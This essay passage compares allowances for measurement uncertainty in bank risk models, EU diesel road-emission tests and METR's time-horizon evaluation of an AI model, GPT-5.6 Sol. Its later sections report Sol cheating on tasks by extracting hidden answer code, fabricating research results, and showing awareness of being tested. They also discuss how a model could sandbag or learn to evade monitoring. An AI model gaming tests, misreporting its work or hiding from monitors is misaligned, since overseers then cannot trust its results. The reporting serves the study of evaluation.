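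The minimum multiplier fell from 3 to 1.5, with up to 0.5 more for poor backtests. But banks must calculate expected shortfall for a period of stress and assume that some positions take much longer than ten days to sell. *On the Basel Liquidity Formula for Elliptical Distributions* (2018) notes that they must also understate the benefits of diversification. Much of the allowance has moved from the multiplier into these assumptions, which serve the same purpose as the pessimistic assumptions in the reactor cooling rule.

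Danielsson and Zhou (2017) find that value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall are both extremely uncertain in small samples, and that expected shortfall is the less accurate of the two. They also find that a bank can easily under-report VaR on purpose without breaking any rules. Supervisors still backtest with VaR because counting the losses that exceed it is easier than checking an average of rare losses.

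### Testing each trading desk

A backtest of a whole bank can miss a bad model if gains on one desk offset losses on another. Under the newer rules, each trading desk has to qualify separately. A desk loses the right to use the bank's model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at 97.5%. Another test checks whether the risk model explains the desk's daily profits and losses, which can expose a model that leaves out some of what the desk trades. A desk that fails has to use the standard calculation.

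The limit of 12 exceptions is lenient. By the binomial probabilities from 1996, a desk whose model is meant to cover 99% of days but covers only 95% would stay within the limit about 52% of the time. Banks have still complained that the tests are too demanding. A market-risk director at Credit Suisse told Markets Media that nobody could be sure how many desks would pass, and that failures could leave banks holding much more capital than the Committee had estimated.

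### The output floor

In 2017 the Committee added a limit that does not depend on the quality of any bank's model. A bank that uses its own models must also use the standard method to calculate its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based. The total it uses cannot be less than 72.5% of the standard result. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion.

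A bank already at the floor gains nothing by lowering its estimates further, whether or not the supervisor finds the error or proves that the bank intended it. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so a low estimate for trading can still reduce the capital it must hold if its other estimates are high enough to keep the total above the floor.

The floor's usefulness also depends on how accurately the standard method measures risk. If that method treats a safe loan and a risky loan alike, a bank at the floor needs the same capital for both and can earn more from the risky one. Regulators let banks use their own models to avoid such distortions.

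### The case for banks' own models

The older standard rules were crude. According to Hendricks and Hirtle, they required US banks to hold capital of up to 8% of the book value of the shares and bonds in their trading portfolios. A bank that had bought shares and also made an offsetting bet against them could face little market risk, but the charge on the shares would be the same as without the bet. A charge based on the bank's own model would take the offset into account.

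Internal models usually give lower capital requirements, which need not mean that banks are cheating. The Basle Committee (1996) reported that the model approach would generally produce a lower capital charge than the standard one on the actual portfolios of several major banks. It considered this appropriate because the models accounted for the benefits of diversification. But optimistic modelling could also lower the charge, and the Committee's comparison could not separate the two effects.

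A model's results are also easier to interpret for one bank over time than across banks. Hirtle (2003), in *What Market Risk Capital Reporting Tells Us about Bank Risk*, found that the reported capital figures tracked changes in an individual bank's risk but added little to what people knew about differences between banks. This finding supports using models to monitor a bank but weakens the case for using them to rank banks or set a common standard.

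Jurisdictions differ in how much of the package they have adopted and when. The European Union has applied the output floor since January 2025, starting at 50% and rising to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. It postponed the new market-risk requirements to January 2027. The UK scheduled most of the package for January 2027 and the part on internal models for market risk for January 2028. In 2025, Canada stopped raising its floor, leaving it at 67.5%. US regulators proposed in 2023 to stop large banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk, but did not adopt the proposal. No US version of the package had taken effect by early 2026.

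### What daily results can reveal

Bank supervisors get about 250 chances a year to check whether a model was right. The results come from real trading, so a bank cannot simply make its portfolio behave well on test days, as some carmakers did with their vehicles. Outsiders can also use this record to study how banks behave, and Begley and colleagues used it to link exceptions to incentives.

Even so, the daily record mainly tests how well a model predicts losses that should occur two or three times a year. The multiplier has to cover the difference between those losses and the much rarer ones that can ruin a bank. Good backtests therefore provide little evidence about whether a multiplier of three, or now 1.5 with stressed data, is large enough.

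AI developers also have an interest in low risk estimates, since a finding that a model is dangerous can delay its release or require expensive safeguards. But regulators have nothing like the 250 daily results for most of the severe harms the European Code covers, and they have no standard calculation from which to set a floor.

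## Car emissions tests and the conformity factor

Banks check their models against real trading every day, but European carmakers long needed only a laboratory test to show that a new type of car met emission limits. Diesel cars passed that test and then emitted several times the limit on the road, and Volkswagen had programmed its cars to behave differently during tests. The European Union responded by introducing a road test. This test raises the limit to allow for measurement uncertainty, which favours the manufacturer.

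### The laboratory cycle

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car in the EU, a national authority has to approve it. In the emissions test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. Until 2017 the schedule was the New European Driving Cycle. Every car went through the same test, so authorities could compare results and hold all manufacturers to the same standard. But the test left out hills, hard acceleration, air conditioning, traffic and bad weather.

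These omissions mattered most for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that inflame the airways and help form smog. A diesel engine produces much more NOx when it works hard, and the official cycle never made it work very hard. One common way to reduce NOx, feeding some of the exhaust back into the cylinders, works best at low load, so a car could emit little NOx in the laboratory but much more when climbing a hill.

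*Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* (2015) found that most of its cars met the NOx limit of 80 mg/km in the laboratory on the official cycle, with averages of 40 to 70 mg/km depending on the technology.

As the limits fell, diesel cars exceeded them on the road by larger multiples. *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) reports that Euro 3 diesel cars emitted about twice their limit of 500 mg/km. Euro 5 cars emitted three to four times their limit of 180 mg/km, and the first Euro 6 cars typically emitted three to seven times their limit of 80 mg/km. The limit fell by 84% between Euro 3 and Euro 6, but these multiples imply that road emissions fell only from about 1,000 mg/km to between 240 and 560 mg/km.

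### Measurements on the road

Portable instruments made it possible to measure this gap. They connect to the tailpipe and record pollutants second by second while someone drives the car. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues, 2014), a report for the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compiled such measurements from 97 trips by 15 cars from six manufacturers, covering about 6,400 km. On average, the cars emitted 7.1 times the Euro 6 limit, or about 570 mg/km. The best car roughly met the limit, while the worst emitted 25.4 times the limit.

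The sample was small and not random. Six of the cars made only one trip each, routes and driving styles differed, and one car was a pre-production model from its manufacturer. Two cars that emitted more than 24 times the limit also raised the average considerably. Without them, and with each car weighted equally, it falls to about 4.4 times the limit. A later ICCT compilation of 541 Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel cars found a similar Euro 6 average of 4.5 times the limit, with only 10% of the Euro 6 cars below the limit. The 2014 average was probably too high, but excess emissions were real and widespread.

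Aggressive driving did not explain the results. Franco and colleagues found that much of the NOx came in spikes of a few seconds, usually when a car climbed a hill, accelerated up a ramp or pulled away from a standstill. The best car showed that manufacturers already had the technology to meet the limit on the road.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Three of the 15 cars were American models that West Virginia University had tested for ICCT. Two of these were Volkswagens, which met the US limits in the laboratory but exceeded them many times over on the road. California's air regulator and the EPA asked the company why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California tested updated cars and found they still emitted too much. The regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the company's 2016 diesel models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted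 that it had installed a defeat device, which weakens a car's emission controls outside the test.

The EPA said the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. In the official test, a car follows a set speed schedule on rollers while the steering wheel hardly moves. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls in full. Otherwise it switched to settings that made them less effective, and NOx emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

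Repeating the official test would not have exposed the rigged cars, since they passed every time. A stricter limit would not have helped either, unless it had been strict enough to fail cars that were not rigged. The regulators needed results from a different kind of test, and AI evaluators need the same when a model can detect their tests.

A large gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove that a manufacturer cheated. Giechaskiel and colleagues attribute the gap to both defeat devices and a test that represented real driving poorly. Some cars, for example, reduced their emission controls outside a certain temperature range, which manufacturers could defend as protecting the engine.

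### Varied and unannounced tests

Manufacturers can design cars to pass any published test, and software can detect the test's pattern. Within days of Volkswagen's admission becoming public, the EPA told carmakers it would add tests under other normal driving conditions, and it did not disclose the details in advance.

According to the European Commission (2017), the road test began with a working group it set up in January 2011, well before the scandal. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass the test to be approved. It takes 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, split roughly equally between town, country and motorway driving. Because the length varies, software cannot simply turn down the emissions controls after a fixed time.

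Manufacturers also gain less from cheating on a road test. The test resembles ordinary driving, so a car that kept its emissions controls on whenever a test might be under way would run cleanly much of the time. A car could still conceivably detect the test, because the instruments typically add 30 to 70 kg and connect to its diagnostics port.

A single drive also covers only some of the conditions in which a car must comply, so a car with high emissions might pass on an easy route. Later rules therefore added more tests. *Real Driving Emissions*, by AECC, an industry association for emission-control technology, says the package adopted in May 2018 covered market surveillance, in which authorities check products on sale, and road tests of cars already in use. Since September 2020, EU law has required each country to carry out at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the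 year before. If the authority picks the car, the manufacturer cannot prepare it specially.

Truck emissions are some evidence that road testing works. European authorities were already checking trucks in service with portable instruments, and ITF, a transport body linked to the OECD, reports that the latest diesel trucks typically emitted less on the road than their limits allowed. The average modern 30-tonne truck emitted less NOx than the average modern diesel car. Trucks and cars differ in other ways, so road testing may not fully explain the difference.

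### How the factor raises the limit

Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. The Commission allowed for this by multiplying the Euro 6 limit by a conformity factor, a method that DieselNet's *EU* describes. A car passes if its road emissions do not exceed this adjusted limit.

| Conformity factor | Road limit for a diesel car | Application to new types of car |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | From September 2017, at the manufacturer's request |
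| 1.5 | 120 mg/km | Planned for January 2020 |
| 1.43 | 114 mg/km | Replaced 1.5 before January 2020 |
| 1.10 | 88 mg/km | From September 2023 |

The first road limit was only slightly stricter than the old Euro 5 laboratory limit of 180 mg/km. But if ICCT's later average is right, a typical Euro 6 diesel emitted about 360 mg/km on the road, so manufacturers still had to cut on-road emissions by more than half.

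### Instrument error and time for industry

The final factor of 1.5 consisted of the limit itself plus a margin of 0.5 for instrument error. But the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), had estimated in its *Preliminary Uncertainty assessment* (2015) that the extra error of road instruments was no more than 30%, or 25 mg/km. About 7 percentage points came from the accuracy required of the instruments, up to 3 from poorly synchronised signals, and up to 20 from drift, a gradual shift in an analyser's readings. Drift hardly matters in the laboratory, where staff measure a collected sample just after calibration, but it can build up during a road test, which can last two hours.

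A margin of 0.3 would have given a road limit of 104 mg/km instead of 120. Giechaskiel and colleagues, who worked for the Commission, defend the 0.5 margin as a conservative estimate because drift might occur at the start of a test and has a larger effect in cars with engines above 3 litres. Pessimistic assumptions about emissions instruments make it easier for a car to pass because the allowance raises the limit, whereas pessimistic assumptions in the reactor rule made it harder for a plant to pass.

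The temporary factor of 2.1 included another 0.6, or 48 mg/km. The Commission attributed this to differences between test routes, which it expected to matter less once manufacturers designed their cars for road tests. The extra 0.6 therefore looks more like time for industry to adapt than an allowance for error, especially since it was temporary and manufacturers had to request it. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* describes the concession as extra time that the Commission granted after industry lobbying.

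Allowing that time was defensible, since carmakers need years to redesign an engine. But a separate deadline would have made clear how much of the relaxation allowed for measurement error and how much gave carmakers time to adapt.

The rules required the Commission to review the margin every year. In 2017 they halved the permitted instrument drift. JRC's first review used data from laboratories, instrument makers and carmakers. It produced two estimates, 0.24 and 0.43, which differed only in their assumptions about drift, and the Commission chose 0.43.

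JRC then did its own tests of instruments from four manufacturers. DieselNet's *JRC publishes assessment report on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2020) gives the resulting margin as 0.32. A year later it was 0.23, according to DieselNet's *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021). The second reduction came partly from a smaller error in measuring exhaust flow (7.5% instead of 10% in town driving) and partly from a change in how JRC calculated the margin.

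The law was slower to change. In early 2021 the margin was still 0.43, which allowed 114 mg/km when JRC's latest estimate would have allowed 98. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*, which reproduces a Commission notice, says that the Commission wanted to remove the margin eventually. A 2023 regulation reduced it to 0.10 for the Euro 6e standard.

### The cities' lawsuit

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which had restricted traffic to reduce air pollution, asked the EU's General Court in 2016 to annul the factors. They argued that the Commission could not set road limits looser than the Euro 6 standard.

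The General Court of the European Union agreed in December 2018 and explained why in *Press Release No 198/18* (2018). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had set the 80 mg/km limit in a law that also required cars to meet it in real driving. The limit was an essential part of that law, so the Commission had no power to change it, but multiplying it by a factor did so in effect.

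The court added that such large factors made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard. If an instrument can be wrong by 40 mg/km, a reading of 120 could mean that the car emits 80, 120 or 160. The Commission had argued that the laboratory test would still apply, but the court answered that a car could emit too much on the road and still pass in the laboratory. It also rejected the allowance for differences between routes, because the Commission could address those by specifying a representative route or requiring more tests.

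In the court's view, the Commission could have corrected the measurements for instrument error but could not change the limit. Dividing a reading of 120 by 1.5 is arithmetically equivalent to multiplying a limit of 80 by 1.5, but the two differ legally because only the second changes the number that Parliament and the Council agreed. The court's objection to the size of the allowance is stronger, since it applies to both methods.

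Despite its ruling, the court kept the factors in force temporarily to avoid legal uncertainty. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association intervened in the case, according to its law firm, Van Bael & Bellis (2022). In 2019 the Commission proposed that Parliament and the Council write the factors into the main law, which would have answered the objection about the Commission's powers. Parliament wanted to phase the allowance out by the end of September 2022, but the proposal had not become law when the appeal ended.

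In January 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the ruling aside. Its *Press Release No 2/22* (2022) explains that the cities had no right to sue because the regulation did not directly concern them. The rules on approving cars govern their sale and registration, so cities could still restrict traffic to protect the environment. The court did not decide whether the Commission had the power to set the factors or whether they were too large.

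The conformity factor therefore stayed in force, and the Commission reduced it to 1.10 the following year. The Euro 7 law of 2024 keeps the 80 mg/km limit for diesel cars and is due to apply to new types from late November 2026.

### Who should benefit from the uncertainty

Manufacturers argue that a car that meets the limit should not fail because of instrument error. A failed test can keep a whole type of car off the market, and the car has already met the limit in the laboratory. Giechaskiel and colleagues also designed their calculation to protect compliant cars, by adding up the possible errors.

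Campaigners reply that manufacturers can use the allowance even when the instruments are accurate, and one group, Transport & Environment, calls it a "licence to pollute". If the road limit is 114 mg/km, a manufacturer can design a car to emit 100 mg/km, and the car will usually pass. JRC's 2015 assessment also suggested that regulators could lower the factor, because one road test may miss the conditions in which a car has high emissions.

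Suppose instrument errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10% of a car's true emissions. With a road limit of 114 mg/km, a car that emits 80 mg/km almost never fails, but one that emits 100 mg/km passes more than 90% of the time. With a limit of 88 mg/km, the 80 mg/km car fails about 16% of the time and the 100 mg/km car passes about 12% of the time. With no allowance for error, the limit is 80 mg/km, so the 80 mg/km car fails half the time and the 100 mg/km car passes only about 2% of the time.

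No factor can remove both kinds of mistake, but a manufacturer can protect itself by building a cleaner car. On the same assumptions, a car that emits 60 mg/km would fail less than once in 1,000 tests even with no allowance. Manufacturers already left such a margin in laboratory tests, where the average Euro 6 diesel was below the limit. People who breathe the exhaust have no similar way to protect themselves. This favours giving the public the benefit of the doubt, at least once manufacturers have had time to redesign their cars.

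Whether the allowance favours the manufacturer or the public matters less as instruments improve. With a margin of 0.5, the road limit is 120 mg/km if the allowance favours the manufacturer and 53 mg/km (80 divided by 1.5) if it favours the public. With a margin of 0.10, the two limits are 88 and 73 mg/km.

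## The disputed time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, the non-profit behind the template for developers' safety frameworks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model had cheated on some tasks. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. This problem was more basic than the one in the emissions dispute, where both sides agreed that a road test should measure how much NOx a car emits per kilometre.

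A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. It is given in hours because METR measures tasks by how long they take people. METR is not a regulator, but a regulator could set a limit on a single figure like this.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. Where it has no reliable human times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

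The model then attempts the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, using software that gives it tools. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula, which METR (2026) set out in a March analysis, simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ). Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β.

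METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model completes 1-hour tasks about 82% of the time and 48-hour tasks about 30% of the time. A limit on the 50% horizon therefore allows substantial success on much longer tasks, which matters if a single success could do serious harm. A regulator could limit the 20% horizon instead, but the same curve puts Opus 4.6's at about 120 hours, at least four times the length of any task in the suite.

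METR calculates a 95% interval by resampling its data from about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. It draws families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits a new curve. It does this many times and reports the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. METR also gives each task in a large family less weight, so that 16 related tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. This addresses the problem of treating variants of one task as independent trials, but the intervals are wide, often a factor of 2 in each direction.

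### Three scores for the same attempts

METR (2026) tested Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. R&D World reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

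METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the flagged attempts. It normally counts cheating as failure, but for Sol it published results under three scoring rules.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
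| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first would make Sol an unremarkable new model, roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last figure is more than 20 times the first.

The standard rule counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated. This is reasonable because a model that copies an answer has not shown that it could have worked the answer out. But the rule may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved the task without cheating. Counting these attempts as successes measures how well the model gets past the checks, which may interest people who worry about AI systems evading controls, but it probably overstates the model's engineering skill. Discarding the attempts avoids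 any assumption about whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

The standard rule also applies only to cheating that METR detects. Any attempt that fooled the reviewers still counts as a success, which could make the 11.3-hour estimate too high, although the other issue could make it too low.

### A limit of 48 hours

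Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 48 hours on the 50% horizon. Sol would pass if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, but not if METR discarded them or counted them as successes.

Allowing for sampling noise does not settle whether Sol passes. If the upper end of the interval must be below the limit, Sol still passes under the standard rule, which gives an upper end of 40 hours. It fails by a wide margin if the cheating attempts are discarded, because the upper end is then 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. If the allowance instead favours the applicant, and a model fails only when its whole interval is above the limit, Sol passes even with those attempts discarded, because the lower end is 13 hours.

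None of the intervals reflects the dispute over scoring, because METR scores every attempt before the resampling starts. If a model cheated in all six attempts at a 20-hour task, resampling can change how often those attempts are drawn, but they always count as failures under the first rule and as successes under the last. The first interval therefore ends at 40 hours, well below the 71 hours that METR gets by dropping the attempts with cheating. A regulator could assign a probability to each rule and combine the results, but those probabilities would reflect its view of what the test is for, and running more attempts would not make them more accurate.

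A fixed factor would have to be at least 24 to cover the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours. With a limit of 48 hours, a model could then pass only if its measured horizon was 2 hours or less, so GPT-5, which METR put at 214 minutes, would fail.

The regulator could instead assume the worst, as the AEC did when it made applicants subtract all the emergency water. Elicitation has no known worst case, but the worst case for scoring is to count every detected cheat as a success. The resulting estimate would justify refusing a certificate, but it is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure, so it would be weak evidence of how capable the model was.

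A better approach may be to make cheating harder. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so an approved method would need to specify both. METR (2026) also revised its task suite in January, removing 15 tasks and updating 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. It added 73 new tasks. The time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of the new mix of tasks and random noise. Repairs improve a test, but a regulator that had set a limit using the old suite would have to reconsider that limit.

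### The March correction

METR's curve fitting also introduced error. Until March 2026, its software penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so their horizons came out too high. Removing the penalty's effect lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Under the invented limit, a correction of that size would turn a failing result of 55 hours into a passing one of 44.

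METR made this correction before testing Sol, so the correction does not change the June figures. But the mistake resembles the one in the NRC-approved fuel codes. Resampling could not expose it because every new curve included the same penalty.

In its March analysis, METR then tried other reasonable choices. Using different curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7, largely because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR also tried to adjust for noise in the human times, which can easily put one person's time off by a factor of three. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, although METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain.

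In one of METR's experiments, better performance lowered the time horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of those failures to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. With few long tasks to constrain it, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length. A regulator could hardly use this measure without first fixing the formula, because a model might pass by doing better on easy tasks.

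Most of METR's alternatives lowered the estimates, but outside researchers have found reasons to raise them. METR bases task lengths on people who succeeded, and ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that accounting for people who tried and failed raises horizons by 28–47% in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator who wanted a pessimistic version of this calculation would have to examine each choice separately, whereas reactor regulators knew which assumptions were pessimistic.

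Another problem is that the same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different improvements in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An allowance stated as a multiple, such as a factor of 2, would protect against a large improvement in some parts of the scale and a small one in others.

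### Too few long tasks

The suite METR used for Sol has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people 8 hours or more. METR measured human times for five of the 31 and estimated the rest. None takes longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already succeed at most of its tasks.

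The 48-hour limit is longer than any task in the suite, so judging whether a model exceeds it requires extrapolating the curve to lengths at which METR has no observations. Only the 11.3-hour estimate for Sol falls inside the range that METR trusts. To certify that a model is below a limit, a regulator needs tasks on both sides of that limit, including some that the model should fail.

Adding tasks narrows the interval. When METR doubled its stock of long tasks in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to write and even more expensive to time, because somebody has to pay a skilled person to work on each for days. Demanding high reliability would multiply the cost. In METR (2026), one of the method's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at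 each length. This matches the rule for tests without failures, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/300, or 1%. The share of tasks that contain errors would also have to be far below 1%, because otherwise even a perfect model would fall short of 99%.

### When a model recognises the test

Cheating can raise a model's score, but a model can also lower its score by deliberately underperforming. To underperform only on tests, it has to distinguish them from ordinary use, which is why evaluators look for evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might also behave better than usual, which would distort tests of conduct more than tests of capability. The European Code requires signatories to limit the risk of deliberate underperformance.

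OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A single run cannot establish a general rate, but the result suggests that a test suited to an early version of a model may not suit a later one. METR observed that Sol showed substantial situational awareness (a grasp of its own circumstances) and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

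Awareness alone does not show that a model held back, so evaluators need evidence of what it did with the knowledge. METR looks for this evidence in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. For Sol, METR again had access to the model's raw reasoning and to OpenAI's updated answers.

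This check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models against their written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. A regulator that relied on the check would need to know how the company had trained the model, which it could not learn from test results.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating could therefore mean either a better model or a worse monitoring system. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't distinguish the two, because that takes deep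 access to the company's internal systems.

An allowance cannot cover deliberate underperformance, because the model could score anywhere from zero to its real ability. Weak elicitation is easier to allow for, since it may lower a score by a factor that evaluators can estimate from experience with other models. Repeating the test would not help if the model underperformed every time, much as Volkswagen's cars passed every official emissions test.

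### How well the tasks represent real work

Even an honest attempt shows only what a model can do on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the result. The time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks, so this narrow range limits its validity. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. On another set of software tasks, OpenAI found that the price people would pay for a task, which should roughly reflect the hours of work involved, did not correlate with a model's success rate.

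OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, has since estimated that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

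These figures suggest that the 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI was no more than about four hours in October, while METR's March analysis had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on METR's own suite. The comparison is rough because the models differ and OpenAI estimated its success rates from its own records. But it supports critics such as Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. He attributes part of the problem to the need for tasks that a program can mark, which favours clear-cut work over messy work.

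A single time horizon could overstate the risk from automated research and still understate the risk from hacking. Some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, have the same clear success condition as a benchmark, and an attacker can try repeatedly. Accepting an overestimate as a precaution would therefore be reasonable for a safety limit only if research inside a company were the sole concern.

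### What trends and comparisons can show

METR's staff agree that the absolute numbers are imprecise. One of them, writing about the method's limitations, said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He defends the measure because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, so a twofold error in one estimate hardly changes the estimated rate of growth. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports him, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

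The growth rate of time horizons can inform some decisions, such as how often to retest. METR estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a twofold error in a horizon shifts the expected date of reaching a given level by 131 days. The estimates for Sol differ by a factor of 24, which is about 4.6 doublings or roughly 20 months of progress, so the dispute is too large to treat in the same way.

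Comparisons between models can also be more accurate than absolute values, because some errors affect both models alike. METR relied on this when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon it estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes). METR had already judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models that copy themselves and escape control. It found that the new model improved in line with the trend and that nothing critical to the risk had changed, so it could call the model low-risk without a precise estimate of its horizon.

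Sol is a harder case for this approach. If two models cheat equally often, the scoring rule may affect both estimates by a similar amount. But METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software, so much of the scoring error was specific to Sol. The European Code's comparison with a safe reference model would have the same weakness if a new model cheated much more than the reference model.

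### How METR judged Sol

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that Sol would make fully automated AI research possible, or that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

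This is a reasoned judgement, but the evidence behind it has limits. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing. The trend helps to show what is likely, but a regulator also wants to detect the unlikely model that is well ahead of it. And the trend may have been changing. A METR investigation of Anthropic in November 2026, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that the company had been improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. That estimate concerns a different company, but it makes the long-term trend a less reliable guide to what a new model can do.

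METR's independence was also limited. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about Sol. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the Anthropic investigation, according to Zvi, the company removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A regulator could receive that evidence in confidence, but outside experts could not check how the regulator had used it.

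### Longer tasks and human judges

Sol's absence from METR's public chart was consistent with METR's doubts. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. As of mid-August, the chart's latest addition, from May, was still an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, provided that METR's estimates of their length are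 sound.

Some of the open-ended tasks call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model cannot pass the first task by finding a hidden answer, because no answer exists until the staff give their opinion. But another group of experts might disagree with them, and a regulator would then have to decide whose opinion to accept.

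## A proposed statistical certificate for automated braking

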